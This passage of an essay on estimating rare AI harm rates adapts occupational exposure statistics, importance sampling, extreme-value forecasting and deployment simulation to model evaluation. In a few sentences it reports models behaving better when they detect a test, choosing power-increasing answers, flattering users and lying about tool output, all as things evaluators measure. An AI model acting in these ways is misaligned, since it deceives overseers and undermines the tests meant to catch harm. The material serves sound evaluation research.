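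With a limit of 0.2% and an almost uninformative prior (flat in the mean of the logs and in the logarithm of their standard deviation), the six deployments give probabilities of 33% for category 2, 41% for category 3 and 26% for category 4. Categories 2 and 3 together give a 74% chance of being under the limit. That is enough to pass at 70% confidence but far too low to pass at 95%, which agrees with the tolerance limits.

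With a more informative prior, hygienists can work with even a single reading. Mulhausen, in *One Is the Loneliest Number*, gives three examples for a limit of 100 parts per million. A reading of 70 gives an 85.9% probability of category 4. A reading of 20 still leaves a 38.7% probability, because a single reading could easily come from a day of low exposure. Mulhausen gives that group a high priority for more monitoring and suggests considering respirators in the meantime. In the best of the three groups, the probability of category 4 is 4.8%, and he considers the exposure acceptable because there is a better than 95% chance that the 95th percentile is under the limit.

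A single reading contains no information about spread, so the estimate of spread comes entirely from the prior. Perkins compared two free programs on the same six data sets. One treats all standard deviations within a range as equally likely, and the other weights them using a historical database of workplace exposures. For each group, both programs gave the same most likely category, and Perkins concludes that the choice of program shouldn't affect a careful decision.

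His own figures show an exception. For silica exposure during maintenance, one program gives a 2.4% probability of category 4 and the other gives 13.6%. A hygienist using Mulhausen's 95% standard would accept the exposure based on the first program's result and reject it based on the second's.

An AI developer has no comparable database of how much harm rates differ between deployments. It could build a prior from its own earlier groups, but until it had measured a fair number of them, the prior would be mostly opinion. A Bayesian analysis of one or two deployments would then give a precise-looking probability that depended largely on that opinion.

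### The largest of 59

An evaluator can also bound the 95th percentile without assuming a particular distribution. The ISO (2014) standard on tolerance intervals covers this *distribution-free* method and the one for normal data.

The arithmetic is the same as for NIOSH's 22 draws, with the top 5% in place of the top 10%. The chance that all the draws come from below the 95th percentile is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59. The largest value among 59 random draws is therefore an upper bound on the group's 95th percentile with at least 95% confidence. For 70% confidence, 24 draws are enough.

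The method works well on the invented company. A sample of 59 deployments would miss all 40 high-rate ones only about once in 850 tries, and otherwise its largest true rate is 0.5%, exactly the 95th percentile. However, the method needs many members. At 2,000 conversations each, 59 deployments require 118,000 graded conversations, while six require 12,000. The bound also doesn't show how much worse the worst member might be, which extreme value methods are used to estimate.

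This method depends on random draws as much as the lognormal method does. If customers volunteer for testing, the largest value among 59 volunteers bounds the 95th percentile only for customers who volunteer.

### From dust readings to harm rates

The percentile in EN 689 is usually taken over worker-days. If a group has 20 workers and 200 working days, it has 4,000 possible readings, and the test checks whether at most 5% exceed the limit. A percentile doesn't work for single AI outputs, because each is either harmful or not. If fewer than 5% of a group's outputs are harmful, the 95th percentile is "harmless", whether the harm rate is 4% or one in a million.

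For AI, the percentile has to be taken across members' harm rates. Each rate is an estimate from many conversations, and hygienists' formulas don't account for the effects of error in those estimates.

Suppose the six rates came from 10,000 conversations per deployment, so that the counts of harmful conversations were 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 10. The average is 4. If all six deployments had the same true rate, chance alone would give the counts a variance of about 4. Their variance is 10.8, so about 6.8 of it reflects real differences between deployments. The lognormal calculation treated all of the variation as real differences, so it overestimated the length of the tail.

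The beta-binomial model, which the company could already use to estimate single members' rates, separates the two. It gives a member a probability of x harmful conversations out of n of

P(x) = C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x conversations from n, and B is the beta function. A program can search for the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. A quicker way is to match the average and the leftover variance, which here gives a = 2.35 and b of about 5,900. The 95th percentile of that beta curve is 0.09%, compared with 0.12% before the correction.

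The logit-normal model does the same job with a different curve. It averages the binomial probability of each count over all the values that the member effect bᵢ might take. The harm rate at the 95th percentile is then the p that solves

ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ + 1.645 σ_B.

Zero counts are another problem for the lognormal method. With 2,000 conversations from each of the six deployments, about three of them would show no harm, and zero has no logarithm. If the company substitutes a small number for each zero, the result depends heavily on the number it chooses. Suppose the counts were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Replacing each zero with half a harmful conversation gives a tolerance limit of 0.14% at 70% confidence, while replacing each with a hundredth of one gives 1.9%. Assuming a lower rate of harm in the deployments with zero counts makes the limit 14 times higher, because it increases the spread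 of the logarithms.

Hygienists face a milder version of this problem when a reading is too low for the laboratory to quantify. BOHS advises against simply substituting half the lowest quantifiable value. If more than 10% of readings are that low and no better method is available, it suggests running the test three times, with a different substitute value each time, and passing the group only if it passes all three. BOHS says nobody has fully validated this approach.

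A beta-binomial model doesn't need a substitute for zero counts, because it assigns them an ordinary probability. With the a and b from the example, a deployment has about a 50% chance of showing no harm in 2,000 conversations. But the model can miss real differences between deployments when the counts are small. The counts 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 vary almost exactly as much as they would by chance alone, so the estimated variation in the true rates is zero, even though those rates might differ tenfold.

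The fitted curve also lacks a margin for the uncertainty from measuring only six members. One way to add it is to take many plausible pairs of μ and σ_B, weight each pair by a prior and by how well it fits the data, and calculate the 95th percentile for each. The value below which 70% or 95% of the weight lies then serves as the tolerance limit. This combination of methods is a proposal for harm rates, not an established test.

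### When the sample misses the worst deployments

All these margins assume that the curve has the right shape. The 400 deployments, which form two clusters, show what happens when it doesn't.

The chance that six random deployments include none of the 40 high-rate ones is

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (355/395) = 53%.

If the company measured those six perfectly, it would find a rate of 0.01% in each. The standard deviation of the logs would be zero, so whatever the value of K, the tolerance limit would be 0.01%, a fiftieth of the true 95th percentile. A limit stated with 95% confidence would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

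In another 36% of samples, exactly one of the six would have the high rate. That single draw would move the 95% tolerance limit from far below the true value to 7.2%, over 14 times the true value.

EN 689's preliminary stage would do worse. If the exposure limit were 0.2%, three deployments at 0.01% would all be below a tenth of the limit, so the group would pass. This would happen 73% of the time, even though 40 of the company's deployments have two and a half times the permitted rate.

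Hygienists have checks for mixed groups. SIST (2018), the Slovenian edition of EN 689, lists examples of groups that need further consideration, including one that is really two groups. Safe Work Australia's *Air monitoring and the workplace exposure limits for airborne contaminants* (2026) advises that a group may need reclassifying if its geometric standard deviation is above 3. Across all 400 deployments that figure is 3.2, so the company would have just exceeded the threshold if it had measured them all. But in a sample of six low-rate deployments it is 1, the lowest possible value, because the check can't detect deployments outside the sample.

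ISHN's *Do industrial hygienists underestimate exposures by taking small sample bases?* (2019) reports a lecture in which the consultant Mark Stenzel argued that hygienists underestimate exposure when they rely on a few samples. The report includes no data, but one would expect underestimates when high readings are uncommon.

A different curve helps only a little. Even if the company knew the exact mean and variance of its 400 harm rates, a beta curve with those values would have a 95th percentile of about 0.32%. That is closer to the true 0.5% than the 0.10% from a normal curve on the log scale, but still too low. It would be better to draw more members, or to find the feature that separates the clusters and estimate each cluster's tail separately.

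### When the worst of many groups looks too bad

Small samples can also produce false alarms. Chance alone could make a tenth of 400 identical deployments look like a high-risk group, and it can mislead a company comparing groups in the same way. Suppose that 20 groups each have a true harm rate of 0.05%, and the company reads 10,000 conversations from each. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 0.096%, nearly double the true rate. This exaggeration grows with the number of groups compared.

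*Partial pooling* reduces this error. The company could treat every group separately, which takes chance differences at face value, or combine all the data into one rate, which hides real differences. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of a group's own rate and the overall rate:

estimate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = n / (n + a + b).

This is the beta-binomial estimate from the grouping procedure, written in another form and applied to groups instead of members. If the groups differ no more than expected by chance, the fitted a + b is very large, w is close to zero, and all 20 estimates are near 0.05%.

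Suppose instead that the groups' true rates do vary, with a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.02%. Then a is about 6.25 and a + b is about 12,500. A group with 10 harmful conversations in 10,000 has an observed rate of 0.10% and a pooled estimate of 0.072%. A group with 100 in 100,000 has the same observed rate but a pooled estimate of 0.094%, because ten times as much data makes chance a less likely explanation for the high rate.

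Partial pooling can also hide an exceptional group. If a small new group had five harmful conversations in 1,000, the same formula would reduce its observed rate of 0.5% to an estimate of 0.083%. That estimate is reasonable if the group is another draw from the same population. If its deployments have a tool that no other group has, the company should include the tool in the model or measure the group further before accepting such a low estimate. Missing a dangerous group may be far worse than investigating a harmless one, so the company should look at the upper end of the group's plausible range as well as the pooled estimate.

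Pooled estimates are also unsuitable for calculating a percentile. In the last example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.020%. With 10,000 conversations from each group, chance would increase the standard deviation of the observed rates to about 0.030%, which makes the tail too long. Pooling moves each estimate toward the middle, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.013% and make the tail too short. The company should take the 95th percentile from the fitted curve and use the pooled estimates only to judge particular groups.

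### Percentiles from short recordings

Percentiles estimated from a sample can be biased even when each measurement is accurate. Mathiassen, Wahlström and Forsman showed this in *Bias and imprecision in posture percentile variables estimated from short exposure samples* (2012), using recordings of how high 20 hairdressers raised their right arm during 73 full shifts. For each shift they knew the true 10th and 90th percentiles of the arm's angle, which averaged 8.2 and 50.3 degrees. They then took every possible continuous sample at each of seven lengths, from five minutes to four hours, and compared its percentiles with those of the whole shift.

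The short samples generally gave a 90th percentile that was too low and a 10th percentile that was too high, and the bias was worse for shorter samples. Five-minute samples also underestimated extreme postures by more in shifts where the true 90th percentile was higher. Individual samples could be far off in either direction. In a typical shift, one 20-minute sample in 40 underestimated the range between the two percentiles by more than 22.7 degrees, when the true range averaged only 42 degrees.

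The bias arises because a short stretch of work contains less variety than a whole shift. A hairdresser keeps her arms up while cutting hair and may keep them down for a long time between customers. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a sample from either period lie close together. Averaging over many such samples doesn't help, since most are wrong in the same direction. Mathiassen and colleagues expect more extreme percentiles to be even more biased, and advise against using the 10th and 90th for samples of two hours or less.

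This error makes the tail of members' rates look too short, which is the opposite of the effect of counting noise. An AI evaluator could make either mistake. If the company split its 400 deployments into many tiny groups and averaged their 95th percentiles, it would tend to underestimate the tail, as with the hairdressers, because most groups would contain few or none of the high-rate deployments.

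Mathiassen and colleagues recommend fixing a threshold and measuring the share of time spent above it, such as time with the arm above 90 degrees. Short samples estimate this share correctly on average, but imprecisely. The equivalent for AI is the behaviour frequency that Jones and colleagues use, which is the share of a group's members above a fixed harm rate. In the invented company, 10% of deployments are above a harm rate of 0.1%. Random samples of six deployments would also average 10%, though more than half of the samples would contain no deployment above that rate.

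Estimating the share of deployments above a harm-rate threshold requires the evaluator to measure each deployment well enough to place it on the correct side. With only 100 conversations from each, most high-rate deployments would show no harm, and the observed share above 0.1% would average about 5%, half the true figure. Sampling more deployments would not correct this underestimate.

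## What can be learned when no harm appears in the sample?

If a company finds no harm in a sample of conversations, the true harm rate may still be above zero. The company can use the sample size to calculate how high the true rate might plausibly be. For rare harms, this upper bound is often too high to be useful, and lowering it requires reading far more conversations. Researchers have tried two ways to learn more from a limited number of outputs. One is to sample from a model that produces the harm more often and correct for the difference. The other is to measure very small probabilities of harm on many prompts and extrapolate from the highest of them.

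### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability p of harm and that the conversations are independent. The chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean sample becomes less likely as the harm rate rises, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

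p ≈ 3/n.

If no harm appears in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives for small clinical trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, but only for samples of more than 30. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. With 10 patients, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

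In the example of the 400 deployments, suppose the company reads 10,000 conversations from one of the low-rate deployments, where the true harm rate is 0.01%. There is a 37% chance that none is harmful. If none is, the rule bounds the deployment's harm rate at 0.03%, three times the true rate. To bring the bound down to the true rate, the company would need to read 30,000 conversations in a row without finding harm, and the chance of that is only 5%.

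The high rate is much easier to rule out. About 600 conversations without harm bring the upper bound down to 0.5%. But if the company read 600 conversations from each of the 40 high-rate deployments, about two of those deployments would, by chance, show no harm in the sample.

### Which harm rate the bound covers

A rule-of-three bound, like any confidence bound on a mean, applies only to the average of everything sampled. After finding no harm in 3,000 conversations sampled from all 400 deployments, the company could correctly conclude that the mean rate of harm is below 0.1%, even though 40 of the deployments have a rate of 0.5%.

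The rule also assumes independence, which fails when many conversations come from a few deployments. Suppose the company draws ten deployments at random and reads 1,000 conversations from each. If all 10,000 are clean, the rule puts the mean below 0.03%, about half its true value of 0.059%. The company would make this mistake about 13% of the time, almost always because the ten deployments include none of the 40. If it instead drew the 10,000 conversations at random from all traffic, the error rate would be 0.3%.

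Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A company can do the same with its exposure groups, but each group's bound depends on the number of conversations sampled from that group. If only 500 of 10,000 clean conversations came from deployments with the unchecked refund tool, the bound for those deployments is 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the full sample.

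*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds from separate groups compounds their pessimism. Suppose the company has 20 groups with equal traffic, reads 10,000 conversations from each, and finds no harm. Each group's bound is 0.03%, so the average of the 20 bounds is also 0.03%. Pooling all 200,000 conversations gives a bound of 0.0015% on the overall mean, which is one-twentieth as large.

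A cautious bound can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a new deployment has had 300 clean conversations, so its bound is 1%, while an older one has had 50 harmful conversations in 10,000, so its bound is 0.63%. If the company sends reviewers wherever the bound is highest, they will go to the new deployment, whose bound is high only because nobody has tested it much. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three for side effects that appeared in no trial, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

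*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating a prior and using the whole range of plausible rates instead of the bound alone. But after a clean sample, the answer depends heavily on the prior. For 10,000 clean conversations, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.01%, and its 95% upper limit matches the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives an average estimate of 0.005%. A beta prior with the mean and variance of the company's 400 deployments gives 0.0016%. This is less than a sixth of the true rate, because a single smooth curve fits the two clusters badly.

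### How far a clean result should change a belief

A clean result can also help someone choose between two possible harm rates. Kaur compares a higher rate p with a lower rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np(1 − r)).

Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 leaves them unchanged.

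A deployment drawn at random from the 400 has a 10% chance of being one of the 40. After 100 conversations with no harm, Λ is 0.61 and the chance falls to 6.4%. After 600, Λ is 0.05 and the chance is about 0.6%. The company can learn this much from 600 conversations because the two rates differ fifty-fold.

It is much harder to tell whether a developer has halved a low harm rate, the sort of improvement Kaur has in mind. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, Λ is 0.77, so a perfect score reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. The table shows roughly how many independent clean trials it takes to reduce those odds further when the lower rate is half the higher one.

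| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is enough for every row at 1%, only the first row at 0.1%, and no rows at lower rates.

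If an evaluator can afford at most N trials and needs Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ, a clean result is informative enough only for harm rates above

p = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful output in 72,000. Below it, even a perfect score on all 100,000 trials would fail to halve the odds. The boundary moves when the assumptions change:

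| Assumptions | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 100,000 independent trials, r = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | 0.0014% |
| The same, with τ = 0.01 | 0.0092% |
| The same, with r = 0.9 (a 10% improvement) | 0.0069% |
| The same, with prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 | about 0.005% |
| The same, with a million trials | 0.00014% |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds before testing that the higher rate is the true one are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). With even odds and a release mistake 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01.

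A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured harm rate, perhaps above the boundary. If that grader finds no harm in the sample, the result covers severe answers as well, but the model is less likely to get such a result.

Testing more skilfully is the most efficient way to move the boundary. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts for the same effect. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds only to two thirds of their previous value.

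Those success rates are illustrative. To measure the first, a developer has to run the same campaign on a model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a result. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the campaign will be less informative than the calculation suggests.

The limit of 100,000 trials is only an assumption. Pinterest already labels up to that many items a day in each policy area, and Angell and colleagues generated 3.13 million outputs from each model they tested. But those outputs came from only 313 queries, and writing a million independent prompts is much harder than generating a million outputs.

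Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the clean result is the stronger evidence if the higher rate is above about 0.13%. A single failure can also be evidence for safety. If the higher rate is 1%, an unsafe model would fail about five times on average, so one failure suggests the lower rate, though less strongly than none would.

These calculations cover only harm on the kind of prompts in the test. A test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on harm elsewhere, because all the harm could come from prompts that the test rarely includes.

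### Sampling from a more harmful model

An evaluator who can run the model privately doesn't have to wait for a rare harm to turn up. *Importance sampling* uses a substitute model that resembles the original but produces the harm much more often. For one prompt, the evaluator:

1. draws k outputs from the substitute,
2. grades each output as harmful or not,
3. divides the original model's probability of producing each harmful output by the substitute's probability of producing it, and
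4. adds up these ratios and divides the total by k, counting the harmless outputs as zero.

As a formula, this is

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th output, h is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the substitute. The ratio has the same role as a survey weight. It reduces the influence of outputs that the substitute produces too often.

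Suppose the original model can give only two harmful answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.008% and B with probability 0.002%. The true harm rate is 0.01%, so 1,000 ordinary samples would show no harm 90% of the time. If the substitute gives each answer 20% of the time, 1,000 samples from it should contain about 200 of each. Each A has a weight of 0.008/20 = 0.0004, and each B has a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 200 × 0.0004 + 200 × 0.0001 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01%.

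The substitute has to produce the same harmful answers as the original. Suppose it gives B 40% of the time but A only once in a million. A run of 1,000 samples will almost always miss A, and the estimate will be about 0.002%, a fifth of the truth. About one run in a thousand will include a single A, whose weight of 80 raises the estimate to 8%. The method is right on average, but nearly every estimate is too low. Pinterest's simulated samples had the same weakness when the sampling relied too heavily on the risk score.

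Angell and colleagues made each substitute by altering the original model so that it was less likely to refuse, then blending the altered model's probabilities with the original's. Blending keeps the substitute close to the original and ensures that it can produce anything the original can. They then used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

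The results were checked against the 10,000 ordinary outputs per query from the test of 313 harmful queries. The table extends the earlier comparison for Llama-3.1-8B to all five open models. "One output" means a single answer with random sampling switched off.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one output | Queries with a harmful answer, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
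| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. For 26% of the queries to Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 10,000 outputs per query was harmful. By the rule of three, the harm rate for each of these queries could still be as high as 0.03%.

With importance sampling, 1,000 outputs per query generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary outputs. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments, and they could estimate a probability of about 0.01% from 500 samples. If harm had that probability, an evaluator who drew 500 ordinary outputs would see none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless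 questions for each fault. Importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was much rarer than invented facts.

### Where importance sampling falls short

To build the substitute, Angell and colleagues needed access to each model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer has this access, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model doesn't. The estimates also depend on an automatic grader, so its errors carry over into them.

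The accuracy check left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary outputs contained no harm, since there was no direct estimate to compare with. Yet those are the queries for which the method would be most useful. For one query, the method put Phi-4's harm probability at five in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. For the same query to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero. The rule of three can't give an upper bound in that case, because the samples came from the substitute rather than from Qwen2.5-7B.

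The queries were also a chosen set, so the results don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. To estimate a deployment's harm rate, the company would have to sample prompts from that deployment, estimate the harm probability of each, and average the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. For longer conversations, they propose simulating the user and multiplying the ratios from all the model's turns. The product would vary much more than a single ratio, so long conversations would probably need many more samples.

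Zero estimates are a wider problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied how often a randomly drawn input makes one particular word a small model's first choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for such inputs and reweighted them often found none for the rarest words, so they estimated the probability as zero.

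Parulekar and Liu instead used *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The program scores each sample by how close it comes to the event, keeps the closest, and makes new samples by slightly altering those. It then raises the minimum score and repeats. If half of the samples are kept each round and the event occurs after 20 rounds, its probability is about 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The program alters the model's internal activity instead of its input text, so it depends on a fitted description of typical activity, and errors in that description bias the result.

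Researchers compared their new method with an older one that tends to overestimate the rarest events. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An evaluator should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing a method.

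None of this is routine yet. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts several methods from statistical physics and describes the field as still at an early stage.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A model will receive far more prompts after release than in testing, so the worst of them may be worse than any tested prompt, even if the estimate for every tested prompt is accurate. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be from the riskiest tested prompts. They begin with each prompt's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the harmful behaviour. This can be informative even if the model has never produced the harm, because it distinguishes a prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of producing it from a prompt with a one in a trillion chance.

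They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that the largest of many independent draws will tend to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the *Gumbel* type. If so, then near the top of the range,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

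where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and ignore the rest. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts the top 1% at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a division by 1.5. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again:

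| Number of queries | −ln p | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Part of the reason for expecting the Gumbel type is an analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any text. They compared the Gumbel line, fitted to the top ten queries, with a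 lognormal baseline fitted to all of the tested queries. An error of 1 on the log scale is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel line | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one harmful output from all queries: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

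An average log error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

Forecasts were much closer in a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average log error was 0.17, which means the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. But the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and a keyword is a crude sign of harm.

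Another experiment comes closest to sampling deployments. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, to represent the ways different customers might set up a model. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under these instructions and measured its probability of choosing an answer that, for example, increased its own power. Forecasts for the worst set of instructions had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, which was too low about nine times in ten. A multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do in real use, and these probabilities were easier to forecast than most harm rates because they were higher.

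These results are a reason to be cautious about trusting a lognormal tail, but they don't directly test the one hygienists use. Hygienists assume that ln p is normally distributed, while the baseline assumes that ln(−ln p) is. In both cases, the typical members determine the shape of the curve, and the evaluator then extends it to members that may behave differently. More data may not help. When the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the baseline's log error for the share above a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the Gumbel line's fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

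The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. A company might meet this assumption for a while by testing on recent conversations, but attackers adapt to what works and customers find new uses. The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, included no margin for uncertainty, and tended to be too high as they extended further. With only ten scores, another random test set could give a noticeably different line.

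### Fitting a tail within each group

Jones and colleagues fit one line to all queries of a given kind. An evaluator with exposure groups could fit a separate line to each group, which might give better forecasts if the groups have different tails. No published study appears to have tested this.

Extrapolating from a mixed group can produce a serious error. Suppose a much larger company has a million deployments in the same nine-to-one mix and measures the harm rates of 50 of them perfectly. The ten highest would typically be five at 0.5% and five at 0.01%. A line fitted to those ten gives a forecast of about 79% for the worst of 10,000 deployments, when the true rate is 0.5%. The forecast is too high because extending the line continues the jump between the two clusters as if it were the start of a long tail. If the company could first separate the clusters by some feature, neither group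 would have a tail to extrapolate, and the error would disappear.

Small groups also make forecasting difficult. The ten highest scores are the top 1% of a 1,000-prompt test but the top 20% of a group of 50 deployments, which may not be extreme enough for the theory to apply. The company could use partial pooling, estimating each group's slope partly from the other groups' data while fitting the height of each group's line separately. This would make the forecasts steadier, with the same risk of hiding an exceptional group.

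The scores are hard to get for deployments because one with no harmful conversations has an observed rate of zero, which has no usable score. The company could instead use importance sampling to get small positive estimates for a sample of each deployment's prompts, then average those estimates. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods this way for single queries but did not try it for groups.

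An evaluator would test the idea by fitting each group's line to some of its members and comparing the forecast with the worst result among a much larger number of held-out members. This is feasible for prompts because a program can write thousands of them. But 400 deployments split into several groups would leave too few to check a forecast, so the evaluator would have to simulate deployments with generated instructions, as Jones and colleagues did.

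## Do samples of past use predict harm rates after release?

A sample of past conversations shows how often the current model caused harm. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how often that model will cause harm, before it has any real conversations to sample. OpenAI has tried to estimate this with *deployment simulation*, which replays old conversations up to a certain point and has the new model write the next reply. When a rate changed by a large amount, the forecasts usually predicted the direction correctly. But in the only test where the forecasts were fixed before anyone saw the results, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

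### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues describe the method in these steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Grade each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour, and use the share that the grader flags as the forecast.
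6. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the simulation can't show harm that builds up over several replies from the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that result may not hold for long conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A grader model checked them for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

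The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

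OpenAI already had another way to predict changes, called Challenging Prompts, which tests each new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, so three releases give 27 comparisons between one model and the next. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Change in the actual rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
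|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

Simulation had a clear advantage only for large changes, and part of that advantage comes from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts gave a tie for all three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, simulation got the direction right for nine of ten large changes, and Challenging Prompts for seven. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

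The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. On a log scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91. But some categories were hundreds of times as common as others, so the previous model's rates would probably also have correlated strongly with the actual ones.

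The results for GPT-5.4 include both very good and very bad forecasts. These six categories show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

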